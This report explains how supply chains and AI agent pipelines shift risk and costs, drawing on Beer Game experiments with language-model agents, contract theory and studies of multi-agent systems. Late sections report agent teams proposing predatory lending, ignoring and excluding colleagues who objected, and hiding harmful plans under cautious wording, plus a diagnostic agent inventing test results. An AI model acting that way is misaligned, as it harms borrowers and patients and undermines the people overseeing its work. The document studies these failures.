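Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang showed in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) that orders can grow as they move up a supply chain even when every manager acts rationally. They named four causes: demand forecasting, order batching, rationing and price fluctuations.

Companies batch their orders to save on paperwork and transport. A shop that sells 10 cases every day but orders 50 every fifth day gives its supplier four days without an order and then a rush, although customer demand never varies. The shop saves on deliveries while the supplier has to prepare for the rush, so batching can shift risk from the shop to the supplier.

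Temporary discounts have a similar effect because customers stock up while prices are low and then stop buying. In a story that operations teachers tell about Volvo, the marketing department discounted a glut of green cars. The factory didn't know about the discount, concluded from the sales that green had become popular, and made more green cars.

Rationing gives customers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 100 cases and divides them in proportion to orders between two customers who need 60 each. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 120 and the other still orders 60, the first gets 67 and the second gets 33. The first customer's extra 17 cases come from the second customer's share, and the supplier can no longer tell how much either of them needs.

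Buyers may also stockpile before a shortage begins. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated drug shortages with language models acting as the US drug regulator, the manufacturers and a consortium of healthcare providers. Proactive warnings increased stockpiling and did less to resolve shortages than reacting to them did. The simulation has only one buyer, so it can't show one hospital taking supplies from another.

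### The Beer Game

Much of the evidence on how people handle these problems comes from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from stock and decide how much to order or brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Orders and deliveries take time, the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week at first and then 8 for the rest of the game.

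John Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule. Customers never bought more than 8 cases a week, but orders peaked at an average of 15 at the retailer and 32 at the factory. Sterman attributed this to players paying too little attention to the supply line, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. He estimated that they counted only 34 percent of it and tried to close 26 percent of any gap between their actual and desired stock each week.

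Suppose a player wants 17 cases in stock or on order and already has 5 in stock and 12 on order, so the player needs no more. A player who counts only 34 percent of the 12 sees a gap of about 8 and orders 2 extra cases. The player repeats this mistake each week until the first delivery arrives, and by then has ordered far too much.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a similar chain with both kinds of rule. When every company used Sterman's estimates, the ratio of order variance to customer demand variance rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. When every company counted its full supply line and kept a fixed target, the ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.19. In 2006, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue also found that orders from human players became more variable up the chain, even after they removed all four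 of the causes that Lee and colleagues had named and told players how customer demand was distributed.

The Beer Game mostly shows the effects of poor decisions. Sterman's teams competed for the lowest combined cost, so no player had a reason to shift costs onto another, and all four positions did much worse than they could have.

### How common the effect is

Real companies amplify demand less reliably than students do. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined US industry data and found that wholesale industries amplified demand, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries. Industries with strongly seasonal demand tended to smooth it, since a factory can build up stock before a busy season it expects.

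Industry totals can hide the effect, because one firm's large order may coincide with another's small one. Bray and Mendelson (2012) therefore looked at 4,689 individual US companies. Purchases varied more than sales at about two-thirds of them, but on average the excess was only about 16 percent of the variability of demand, far below the 112 percent in the worked example. However, their quarterly figures miss swings that cancel out within three months.

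### AI agents in all four roles

In 2026, researchers put language models in all four roles of the Beer Game and compared them with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Each agent saw its own stock, backlog, latest order and latest delivery. Its instructions were to minimize "your total supply chain costs", which could mean either its own costs or the whole chain's.

The researchers also tested two simple aids: telling every agent what customers were buying, and setting a budget cap that limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand. The figures below are average costs for the whole chain over 20 weeks. The student teams averaged 3,207.

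| Model | No aid | Demand shared | Budget cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The cap reduced costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. It made little difference to the Qwen model, which rarely needed it. With both aids, the Qwen chain cost 80 percent less than the average student team.

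A few disastrous games greatly raised the students' average cost, while the median team's cost was only 1,735. Seven of the eleven teams beat GPT-5 mini's unaided average, and one beat the Qwen model's. The researchers left out a twelfth team, whose costs exceeded 208,000. The better models avoided the worst human results, but only the Qwen model clearly did better than a typical team.

More information didn't always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but more advanced models did worse with this information than with current demand alone. Showing agents their supply line helped little and often made the swings larger. This is surprising because ignoring the supply line is the main mistake human players make. Agents may see their supply line and still not use it correctly.

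### The same game, thirty times

A company that lets an AI agent place its orders also needs to know how much can go wrong in a bad run. The researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times per model, with identical customer demand and instructions.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
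| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Orders also varied more between runs further up the chain. In week 15, the Qwen retailer placed almost the same order in every run, while the orders of the distributor and factory differed widely. These differences grew as the weeks passed. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation between weeks of one game, whereas this one concerns variation between runs in the same week. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused it.

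A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model shows how. Suppose each company's stock target contains a random error with a variance of 1. An error that raises this week's order lowers the next one, so these errors add 2 to the variance of the company's orders. If each company also doubles the variance of the orders it receives, the variance is 2 at the retailer, 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 at the wholesaler, 14 at the distributor and 30 at the factory. Making every agent consistent enough to cut the error's variance to 0.1 would divide all four numbers by ten, but the variance of the factory's orders would still be 15 times that of the retailer's.

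The usual way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 samples per order, but neither reduced the variation between runs. Taking the median gave similar results. They conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, so extra samples repeat the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog.

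Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found even larger differences between runs in a separate supply chain game. In two games with the same model and the same customer demand, the top supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8 in one and 134 in the other. Failed calls to the models had counted as orders for zero units in the first batch of games, which exaggerated the swings, but these two games had no failed calls. Each game lasted only 12 periods, and Amar warns that the three demand patterns used are far too few to show how a given model responds to a given disruption.

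### Training agents on the whole chain's costs

After running the Beer Game 30 times, the researchers tried to train Qwen-3 4B to follow a better ordering policy. The model played groups of complete games in all four roles. Training made a decision more likely if the costs that followed it were lower than in the other games of the group, and less likely if they were higher. Four copies of the trained model then ran the four companies, each with access only to its own company's figures.

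After training, the mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353, and the relative spread from 26 to 13 percent. The practice games used random demand, while the test used the standard jump from 4 to 8 cases, so the model had learned to handle more than one pattern. A budget cap on the untrained model cut the mean cost by about 22 percent and the worst run by 45 percent, and reduced the spread to 12 percent. The cap needs no training, but someone has to choose a limit that still lets the agents respond when demand rises. Adding the cap to the trained model helped only slightly.

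The researchers also trained a separate model for each of the four companies, using only that company's costs. This chain did worse than the untrained one. They conclude that optimizing each company separately doesn't produce coordination and that the better method needs cost information from the whole chain. This would match the simulated chemical plants, where controllers with separate objectives caused instability and a shared objective prevented it.

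The comparison is good evidence for pooling experience across a chain, but weaker evidence that each agent needs a system objective. The researchers tried scoring decisions on the whole chain's cost and on each company's own cost. The version that worked best, whose results they report, used the company's own cost from that week onward. The main difference from the version that failed was therefore that one model learned from all four companies' experience. A rule that leads a retailer to over-order may do badly at the factory, and a single model has to find a rule that works in both places.

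### When one company gains and another pays

Risk has been transferred only if one company's costs fall while another's rise, so large swings in orders don't prove a transfer. In Amar's game, agents running on two of the three models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions and then ordered in bulk, although frequent small orders would have cost them no more. The buyers saved nothing on ordering and had to pay for storage, so the much larger swings their supplier faced look like a side effect of poor ordering. Even a textbook ordering rule amplified demand about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the top supplier.

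*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of this transfer. The researchers mixed stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5) with weaker ones (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1) in the same supply chain. Each agent had to minimize its own company's cost, and the researchers ran every combination 32 times. Upgrading all four agents reduced their combined cost from 751 to 487 with the DeepSeek models and from 642 to 567 with the GPT models.

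Upgrading only the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, however, lowered that company's own cost but raised the other three companies' combined costs by more. The chain's total cost was therefore higher than with four weak agents. A manager who looked only at the upgraded company's accounts would have judged the new model a success. Upgrading only the retailer brought moderate improvements, perhaps because the retailer sees real customer demand while the others respond to orders shaped by another company's decisions.

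When every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four companies, the pattern disappeared. Total cost fell to 407 with four strong DeepSeek agents and 412 with four GPT-5 agents. But the prompts in these runs also included an instruction to "make globally optimal decisions", so the improvement may come partly from the new objective. If so, sharing data between companies that still minimize their own costs would help less than these figures suggest.

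Sharing information between just two neighboring companies may be enough to steady orders. In another experiment in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), it steadied them about as much as full sharing did. The researchers then gave stronger models to the two sharing companies in a chain of weak Llama agents, and orders became about as steady as in a chain run entirely by the stronger Qwen model. This contrasts with the harm from upgrading a single company, but the second experiment upgraded two agents, let them share information and used different models, so it's unclear which difference mattered. It also measured how much orders varied, not how much each company paid.

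Telling agents to serve the whole chain doesn't rule out harm to a neighbor either. Joo and colleagues told every agent in their typhoon simulation to minimize the chain's total cost. They used more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In normal weather, orders in all four chains varied less than customer demand, so the bullwhip effect is not inevitable when AI agents do the ordering. The agents knew how demand was distributed, which makes the task easier.

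Then a warning gave a 50 percent chance that a typhoon would close the port that supplies the importer. Under a simple ordering rule, a good response was for only the importer to build up extra stock. When it did so and the port closed after an updated warning, the chain's cost fell by about 12 points, from 709 to 697. When all four companies added the same buffer, the retailer and the wholesaler drained the importer's stock before the closure. The retailer's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days, but the importer's rose from 108 to 147, and the chain's cost rose by 78. The shortage had moved from the retailer to the importer, although extra storage costs may have canceled the retailer's gain.

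Three of the four AI chains overreacted in a similar way, with even the retailers and wholesalers stocking up. On average the warning raised costs in all four chains, most of all in the Sonnet chain, but the increase was statistically significant only for the two Claude models. When the port closed after an updated warning, the Sonnet wholesaler kept ordering more than it would have without the warning, and the importer's backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days.

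The other Sonnet companies didn't benefit. Their backlogs hardly changed, and together they paid about 110 more to store goods. The importer suffered most from its neighbors' decisions, but the neighbors lost money too, so this was a mistake rather than a successful transfer. Each agent knew where the port was and had the right objective, but none could see how little stock the importer had left.

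## Contracts that leave suppliers holding the risk

In the typhoon simulation, the wholesaler gained nothing when its orders drained the importer's stock. But real buyers often do gain when a supplier takes a loss, and they can arrange this through the contract without changing how much they order.

| Contract term | What leaves the buyer's accounts | Where it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel an order | The loss on goods the buyer can no longer sell | The supplier, which has already paid for materials and labor |
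| Longer payment terms | The need to borrow, since cash stays with the buyer for longer | The supplier, which must borrow or spend less until the money comes |
| Stock held by the supplier | The cost of storing goods, and the loss if they don't sell | The supplier's warehouse and accounts |
| Just-in-time delivery, in which parts arrive shortly before the buyer uses them | Storage space and the cash tied up in parts | The supplier, if it has to keep stock or spare capacity ready, and the buyer's own production line, which stops if a delivery is late |

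All four can improve a buyer's figures without reducing the two companies' combined risk, but both companies can gain if bearing the risk costs the supplier less than it would cost the buyer.

### One selling season in numbers

Suppose a shop has to order a fashion item before the season starts and can't reorder. It sells each item for 10 and pays the supplier 6, and the supplier's production cost is 2. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and unsold items are worthless. If the shop orders q items, it will on average have q²/200 left over. The expected profit of the two companies together is

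10(q − q²/200) − 2q = 8q − q²/20,

which is highest at q = 80. The shop's own expected profit is

10(q − q²/200) − 6q = 4q − q²/20,

which is highest at q = 40. The shop orders too little because an unsold item costs it 6 but costs the chain only 2. The other 4 is the supplier's margin.

*Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts* (Cachon, 2003) reviews several contracts that correct this. In a buyback contract, the supplier pays the shop a refund for each unsold item. A refund of 5 per item changes the shop's expected profit to 4q − q²/40, so the shop orders 80 items. The table compares this contract with other arrangements.

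| Arrangement | Wholesale price | Items made | Shop's profit | Supplier's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 6 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Refund of 5 | 6 | 80 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Refund of 6 | 6.8 | 80 | 128 | 192 | 320 |
| Refund of 6 | 6 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Supplier keeps the stock and the shop orders as it sells | 6 | 67 | 178 | 133 | 311 |

Moving part of the risk to the supplier raises the shop's and supplier's combined profit by a third. With a refund of 5, the shop receives the whole gain, because the supplier's extra sales only just cover the refunds. Raising the refund to 6 and the wholesale price to 6.8 leaves both better off than without a refund.

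A refund of 6 at the original price shifts too much risk to the supplier. The shop can no longer lose money on an unsold item, so it orders 100. Compared with a refund of 5, the shop gains 40 and the supplier loses 60. A right to cancel an order without paying after the goods are finished has much the same effect.

In the last row, the supplier decides how much to make and bears the whole loss on unsold items. The total is much higher than with no refund, because the supplier loses only 2 on each unsold item, while the shop would lose 6. But the supplier earns 27 less than before. A supplier with other customers could refuse these terms, but one that depended on this shop might have to accept them.

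Cachon advises companies to negotiate the refund and the wholesale price together. With the price fixed at 6, the supplier would do best with a refund of about 3.33 and the shop with a refund of 6, and their combined profit would be 300 either way. Buybacks also require the supplier to check how much stock is left, and the cost of checking may exceed the gain.

The model assumes that both companies care only about average profit. Without a refund, the supplier is guaranteed a profit of 160. With a refund of 5, it still averages 160, but its result ranges from a profit of 320 to a loss of 80. A supplier with small reserves might not survive a run of bad seasons.

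### Cancelled garment orders in Bangladesh

In March 2020, clothing shops in Europe and the United States closed because of Covid-19, and many brands cancelled orders that factories had already begun or finished. For *Abandoned?*, Anner (2020) surveyed 316 of Bangladesh's roughly 2,000 garment suppliers online between March 21 and 25. Just over half had lost more than a quarter of the orders they had in progress. When buyers cancelled, in 72 percent of cases they refused to pay for materials the supplier had already bought, and in 91 percent they refused to pay the cost of production.

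Lockdowns in China had already delayed fabric deliveries to some suppliers, and more than half of those affected said buyers penalized them for shipping late. About 80 percent of all respondents said payments arrived late, mostly by more than ten days.

Much of the loss then fell on the workers. Among suppliers that lost orders without compensation, 72 percent said they couldn't pay anything to workers they sent home temporarily, and 80 percent couldn't pay severance to those they dismissed. By then, 58 percent of suppliers had shut down most or all of their operations.

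The contracts didn't clearly allow these cancellations. Many buyers invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a party when an extraordinary event prevents it from doing what it promised. Anner cites a fashion lawyer who said most such clauses don't list pandemics as a reason for not paying. But a factory that needs next season's orders may be reluctant to sue, so a buyer with enough bargaining power can cancel even if the contract doesn't allow it.

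The survey covers only the suppliers' side during a single week, and those hit hardest may have been more likely to respond. By April 1, six large buyers, including H&M and Inditex, had committed to pay for all orders that were finished or in production, while ten others had not. The buyers didn't cause the collapse in demand, and they were losing money too. But they chose who would bear the loss, and Anner argues that it fell on the companies and workers with the least access to credit.

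### Paying suppliers later or sooner

A supplier that waits for payment is lending money to its customer. *Can Paying Firms More Quickly Affect Aggregate Employment?* (Barrot and Nanda, 2017) gives the example of a firm with $1 million in annual sales whose customers pay after 30 days. The firm always has about $80,000 tied up in unpaid invoices. If its customers paid after 15 days, it could use about $40,000 of that to grow.

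In 2011, a US reform called Quickpay cut the federal government's payment time for small contractors from 30 days to 15, which sped up payment on about $70 billion of contracts a year. Barrot and Nanda compared industries in counties where small firms had many of these contracts with those where small firms had few. For each dollar of sales that the government paid sooner, annual payroll was nearly 7 cents higher after four years, mostly because firms hired more people. The effect was strongest where small firms found it hardest to borrow.

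From these results, Barrot and Nanda estimated that outside finance cost the contractors about 40 percent a year, though that number depends on their economic model and on conditions after the financial crisis. Suppose a large buyer that can borrow at 5 percent starts paying the firm in the example after 30 days instead of 15. The buyer saves $2,000 a year in interest on the $40,000, while the supplier's financing costs rise by $16,000 at the 40 percent rate. In the report's first model, this would be a transfer with m = 8.

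Faster payment also reduced hiring at other local firms, because the contractors' own hiring pushed up wages. The published version, *The employment effects of faster payment* (Barrot and Nanda, 2020), concludes that the reform increased employment overall, but that the net effect was close to zero in places where workers were already scarce.

Quickpay shortened payment times, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a buyer lengthens them. A 2014 study by Murfin and Njoroge, which Barrot and Nanda cite, found that long payment terms forced suppliers with limited access to finance to cut investment.

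### Who paid for the 2025 tariffs

When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, American clothing companies had to decide how much of the cost to pass back to their suppliers. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Commercial priorities, human costs* collected media reports, supplier disclosures and union testimony between April and December. Buyers in several countries paused orders, demanded lower prices or asked suppliers to pay part of the tariff. In India, where the tariff reached 50 percent, some buyers wanted suppliers to bear 20 to 30 percent of the added cost.

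Surveys suggest that such demands were common beyond these individual cases. In December 2025 the Confederation of Indian Textile Industry surveyed exporters about the tariffs' effects. According to Apparel Resources' *India* (2026), 83 percent reported smaller orders, 74 percent reported demands for discounts, and 48 percent reported cancellations or postponements. The Financial Express reports a survey of 25 US fashion companies in which more than two-thirds had delayed or cancelled orders.

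Trade data, however, suggest that foreign exporters bore only a small share of the tariffs. Economists at the New York Fed and Columbia University estimated that share at 6 percent from January to August 2025. ITIF (2026) explains that this means exporters cut their prices by an average of 0.6 percent in response to a 10 percent tariff. Their share rose to 14 percent in November, according to PYMNTS's *Tariff Burden Shifts as Foreign Exporters Cut Prices, NY Fed Says*. A German study put the exporters' share at about 4 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Americans Bear Almost All the Cost of Trump Tariffs, Study Shows* (2026). The Tax Foundation reports that a newer paper by Freund found that exporters bore more than earlier studies had estimated.

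Both kinds of evidence can be right. The price studies cover all imports, and garment suppliers may have had less bargaining power than the average exporter. Some suppliers refused the discounts buyers demanded, so those demands didn't lower prices. Prices also don't reflect the loss on an order that never shipped. One Bangladeshi manufacturer turned down a price cut of 25 to 30 cents per item and lost an order worth $750,000.

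Absorbing even a small share of a tariff can cost a supplier much of its profit. If an exporter cuts its price by 0.6 percent for every 10 points of tariff, a 50 percent tariff takes 30 cents off the price of a $10 shirt. A factory that had been making 50 cents on each shirt would lose more than half its profit.

### When a supplier fails

A buyer that weakens its supplier may lose more than it saves. Suppose the buyer that saves $2,000 a year by paying later also raises its supplier's annual risk of bankruptcy by 1 percentage point, and that losing the supplier would cost the buyer $500,000. The added risk has an expected cost of $5,000 a year, so the buyer is $3,000 a year worse off on average. This is easy to miss because the finance department sees the saving every year, while the loss would fall on the factory and may not happen for decades.

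Natural disasters show how far such a loss can spread, because they stop some firms without damaging their customers' plants. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 30 years of major US disasters, using records in which listed companies name their largest customers. When a disaster hit a supplier's home county, the supplier's customers saw their sales growth fall by 2 to 3 percentage points and their shares lose about 1 percent of their value. Customers who had bought from the supplier only in other years saw no such drop, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation.

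The damage was concentrated among suppliers whose products were hard to replace, such as those with many patents or high research spending. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. This ratio compares sales, not profits, and a missing part can hold up a product worth far more than the part. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, although the disaster had not hit them.

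Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a database covering about half of Japan's firms to trace the effects of the country's 2011 earthquake. The year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers, and 3.1 points lower at firms that had sold to customers in the area. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of Japan's output. Using a model of the economy, the researchers estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points, but would have reduced it by only 0.21 without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

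Neither study looked at suppliers that failed because of a buyer's contract terms. A bankruptcy may come with more warning than an earthquake, giving customers more time to find a replacement, but a bankrupt supplier may never reopen.

Competitors often share suppliers, so if one buyer's payment terms drive a supplier out of business, the buyer's rivals bear part of the loss. This gives each buyer less reason to keep its suppliers financially healthy. In 2008, when General Motors and Chrysler were close to collapse, Ford's chief executive told the US Senate that losing either would threaten Ford, because 80 percent of their supplier networks overlapped.

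### The case for lean inventory

Just-in-time delivery can remove costs as well as move them. If the supplier learns to make small batches as the buyer needs them, neither company has to store much, and less stock becomes obsolete when the design changes. If the supplier still makes large batches and stores them in a warehouse near the buyer's factory, the stock has only changed owners. The buyer's inventory figure falls by the same amount in both cases.

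A factory with low stock also discovers faults sooner. Suppose it uses 100 parts a day, in the order they arrive, and the supplier's machine drifts out of adjustment. With ten days of parts in stock, the factory discovers the fault after the supplier has made about 1,000 bad parts, compared with about 100 if it holds one day of stock. The larger stock would, however, keep the factory running through a ten-day interruption in deliveries.

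A hard-to-replace component therefore justifies more spare stock than a standard bolt. But a buyer that considers only its own losses may still keep too little. Suppose keeping a month's spare stock would cost the buyer $30,000 a year, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that deliveries stop for a month. Without the stock, the interruption would cost the buyer $400,000 and its other suppliers $300,000 in lost profit. The stock would save the buyer an average of only $20,000 a year, so the buyer does without it. Counting the other suppliers' losses, it would save an average of $35,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

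## AI agent pipelines whose parts are tuned or instructed separately

In an agent pipeline, several AI agents work on one job, and one agent's output becomes another's input. Instructions set out what each agent must deliver, much as a contract does for a supplier. A manager agent or a simple program usually splits the job into subtasks, gives each one to a different agent and passes the results along. This lets agents specialize and work in parallel, but each may see only its own instructions and what the others send it.

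An AI agent can do its own task well and still make the overall result worse. Suppose a manager agent has to plan a trip for under $1,000, and gives the flight to one agent and the hotel to another. The flight agent could save $40 with a ticket that lands at 2 a.m., leaving the hotel agent to pay $120 for an extra night. Or the manager could leave the budget out of its instructions, and each agent could spend $600 on an excellent option, putting the trip $200 over budget. If the two agents share a quota of 100 web searches, the flight agent could use 90 of them, leaving the hotel agent to choose with very little information.

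### The best model for each step

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers choose each agent by its own score. The study used the records of 2,400 real patients who had acute abdominal pain and one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. The job had three steps: requesting examinations and tests; classifying lab results as high, normal or low; and ranking the possible diagnoses.

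The researchers first had eight language models each do the whole job alone on about half the cases, then picked the best model for each step. GPT-4o gathered information most efficiently, GPT-4.1 classified the most lab results correctly (85.4 percent), and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the most correct diagnoses (78 percent). The researchers combined these three into a "best of breed" pipeline and compared it with 25 others on 1,190 new cases.

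| | Best of breed | Most accurate pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Cases where the first agent gathered too little information | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Cases where the last agent invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The best-of-breed pipeline beat 20 of the other 25 on information gathering but only two on diagnosis. The best single model working alone also did better than it, scoring 75.6 percent.

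The errors often began when the first agent stopped before it had essential information, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. The diagnosing agent then tried to order tests itself, which the pipeline didn't allow, and made up the results. The best-of-breed pipeline was wrong in 174 cases that the most accurate pipeline got right. Invented results accounted for 81 of these errors and missing information for another 63.

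The score that Bedi and colleagues used to choose the first agent may have contributed. It was the share of recommended test types that an agent covered, divided by the number of tests it ordered. An agent that orders 6 tests and covers 6 of 10 recommended types scores 0.6/6 = 0.10. A more thorough agent that orders 10 tests and covers 8 types scores 0.8/10 = 0.08, even if one of its extra tests is the scan that settles the diagnosis. Across all the systems in the study, this score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

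The most accurate pipeline used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two steps and GPT-4o for the diagnosis. GPT-4o alone was slightly worse at diagnosis than Gemini, so by the scores used to choose the agents, the better pipeline had a weaker agent in every position. Bedi and colleagues blame incompatibility between the agents, since the diagnosing agent handled information from an unfamiliar agent poorly. Nothing in the test rewarded the first agent for stopping early, so it wasn't deliberately offloading work. The people who chose it had used a score that left out what the next agent needed.

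The ten-point gap probably overstates the damage, because the researchers used the same 1,190 cases to identify the most accurate pipeline and to measure the gap. Pipelines that used one model for all three steps are a fairer comparison, and their median accuracy was 74.3 percent, still nearly 7 points higher. All the patients came from one hospital, and the models are several generations old. Newer models may be less likely to invent a missing result, but an agent chosen by the same score could still stop too early.

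### Instructions that leave out the wider goal

Compatible agents can still fail if their instructions omit something that matters. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem, such as raising a bank's profits from lending, that real companies had tackled by breaking the law. In the other two, a software team built a news recommendation system and a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, made the business and ethical goals conflict, so that recommending false stories brought more views, for example, and treating fewer patients cost less.

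Language models graded the consultancy's proposals using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code and counted false articles and missed sepsis cases. All scores ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows the average difference in score between a team and a single agent built on the same model.

| Tasks | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
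|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three settings. The blog post *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports an especially sharp contrast in the lending task, where the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programs instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and steering them into repeated refinancing. If a bank followed that advice, it would profit at the expense of borrowers, who are the neighbors in this case.

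Refusals explain only part of the difference. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics in the consultancy tasks. After the researchers removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points.

Crowdworkers who didn't know which system had written each proposal also preferred the single agents' proposals. They rated 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, averaging 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 1.74 when language models graded the same proposals. The crowdworkers were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

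### How the constraint disappeared

Judging from the transcripts, the teams seem to have overlooked ethics when they divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow tasks, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, contributed without considering the proposal as a whole. Some of them ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then left those colleagues out of later messages. Others added cautious language to a harmful plan without changing the plan.

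One run of the news task shows how completely a constraint can disappear. The single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a likely falsehood lost much of its score. The team's documentation also promised to minimize misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The two formulas can rank the same stories in opposite orders. For example, a false story might have an engagement score of 1 and a misinformation score of 0.9, and an accurate one scores of 0.6 and 0.1. With confidence at 0.8 for both, the single agent's formula gives the false story 0.37 and the accurate one 0.56, while the team's formula gives them 0.87 and 0.31. In the actual run, 88 percent of the team's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for the single agent. The team's formula would be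 a sensible way to choose articles for a moderator to check, so the agent that wrote it may simply have misunderstood what the ranking was for.

Reviewers did little to prevent such failures. Shen and colleagues expected extra agents to catch mistakes, but those reviewing code mostly ran existing tests and approved the work. In another run of the news task, one agent approved a strategy that maximized misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm. The researchers suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes another is responsible for ethics.

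### How far the gap depends on the model

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. It also removed most of the teams' business advantage, so dividing the work made little difference to ethics or business results. In the news task, it made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap remained. Safer individual agents can therefore make a safer team, but these results don't guarantee that they will.

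The gap was mostly absent from the GPT models tested. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without a team. Teams of GPT-5 mini were less effective than single agents because they often failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers graded GPT proposals against OpenAI's own published rules, they found differences in only some scenarios. But Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to Opus 4.1's.

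Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and lines of communication of 90 consultancies, and none of these had a strong effect. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more.

These models date from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Better models alone may not be enough, since several of the much newer agents in the typhoon simulation overstocked in ways that hurt a neighbor, despite instructions to serve the whole chain.

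### Competition for a shared server

Agents can also harm each other by drawing on the same limited resource. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built 15 simulated scenarios to study this and other failures. In each, they gave language models roles, goals and fixed rules, then checked for failure using a test they had chosen in advance. They ran many conditions only three to ten times, so the results show what can go wrong but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a working system.

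In one simulation, five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power in each round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units, and the quality of its work improves with the amount it receives. If the total request T exceeds 20, the server slows down and each agent receives only

its request × (20/T)².

| Requests | One agent receives | Each of the other four receives | Total |
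|---|---|---|---|
| All request 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| One requests 8, the others 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| All request 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An agent that raises its request from 4 to 8 gains 1.6 units, while the others lose a total of 4.9, so m in the report's first model is about 3. Each agent receives the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do. Five agents that consider only their own share therefore end up with 2 units each and waste half the server's capacity.

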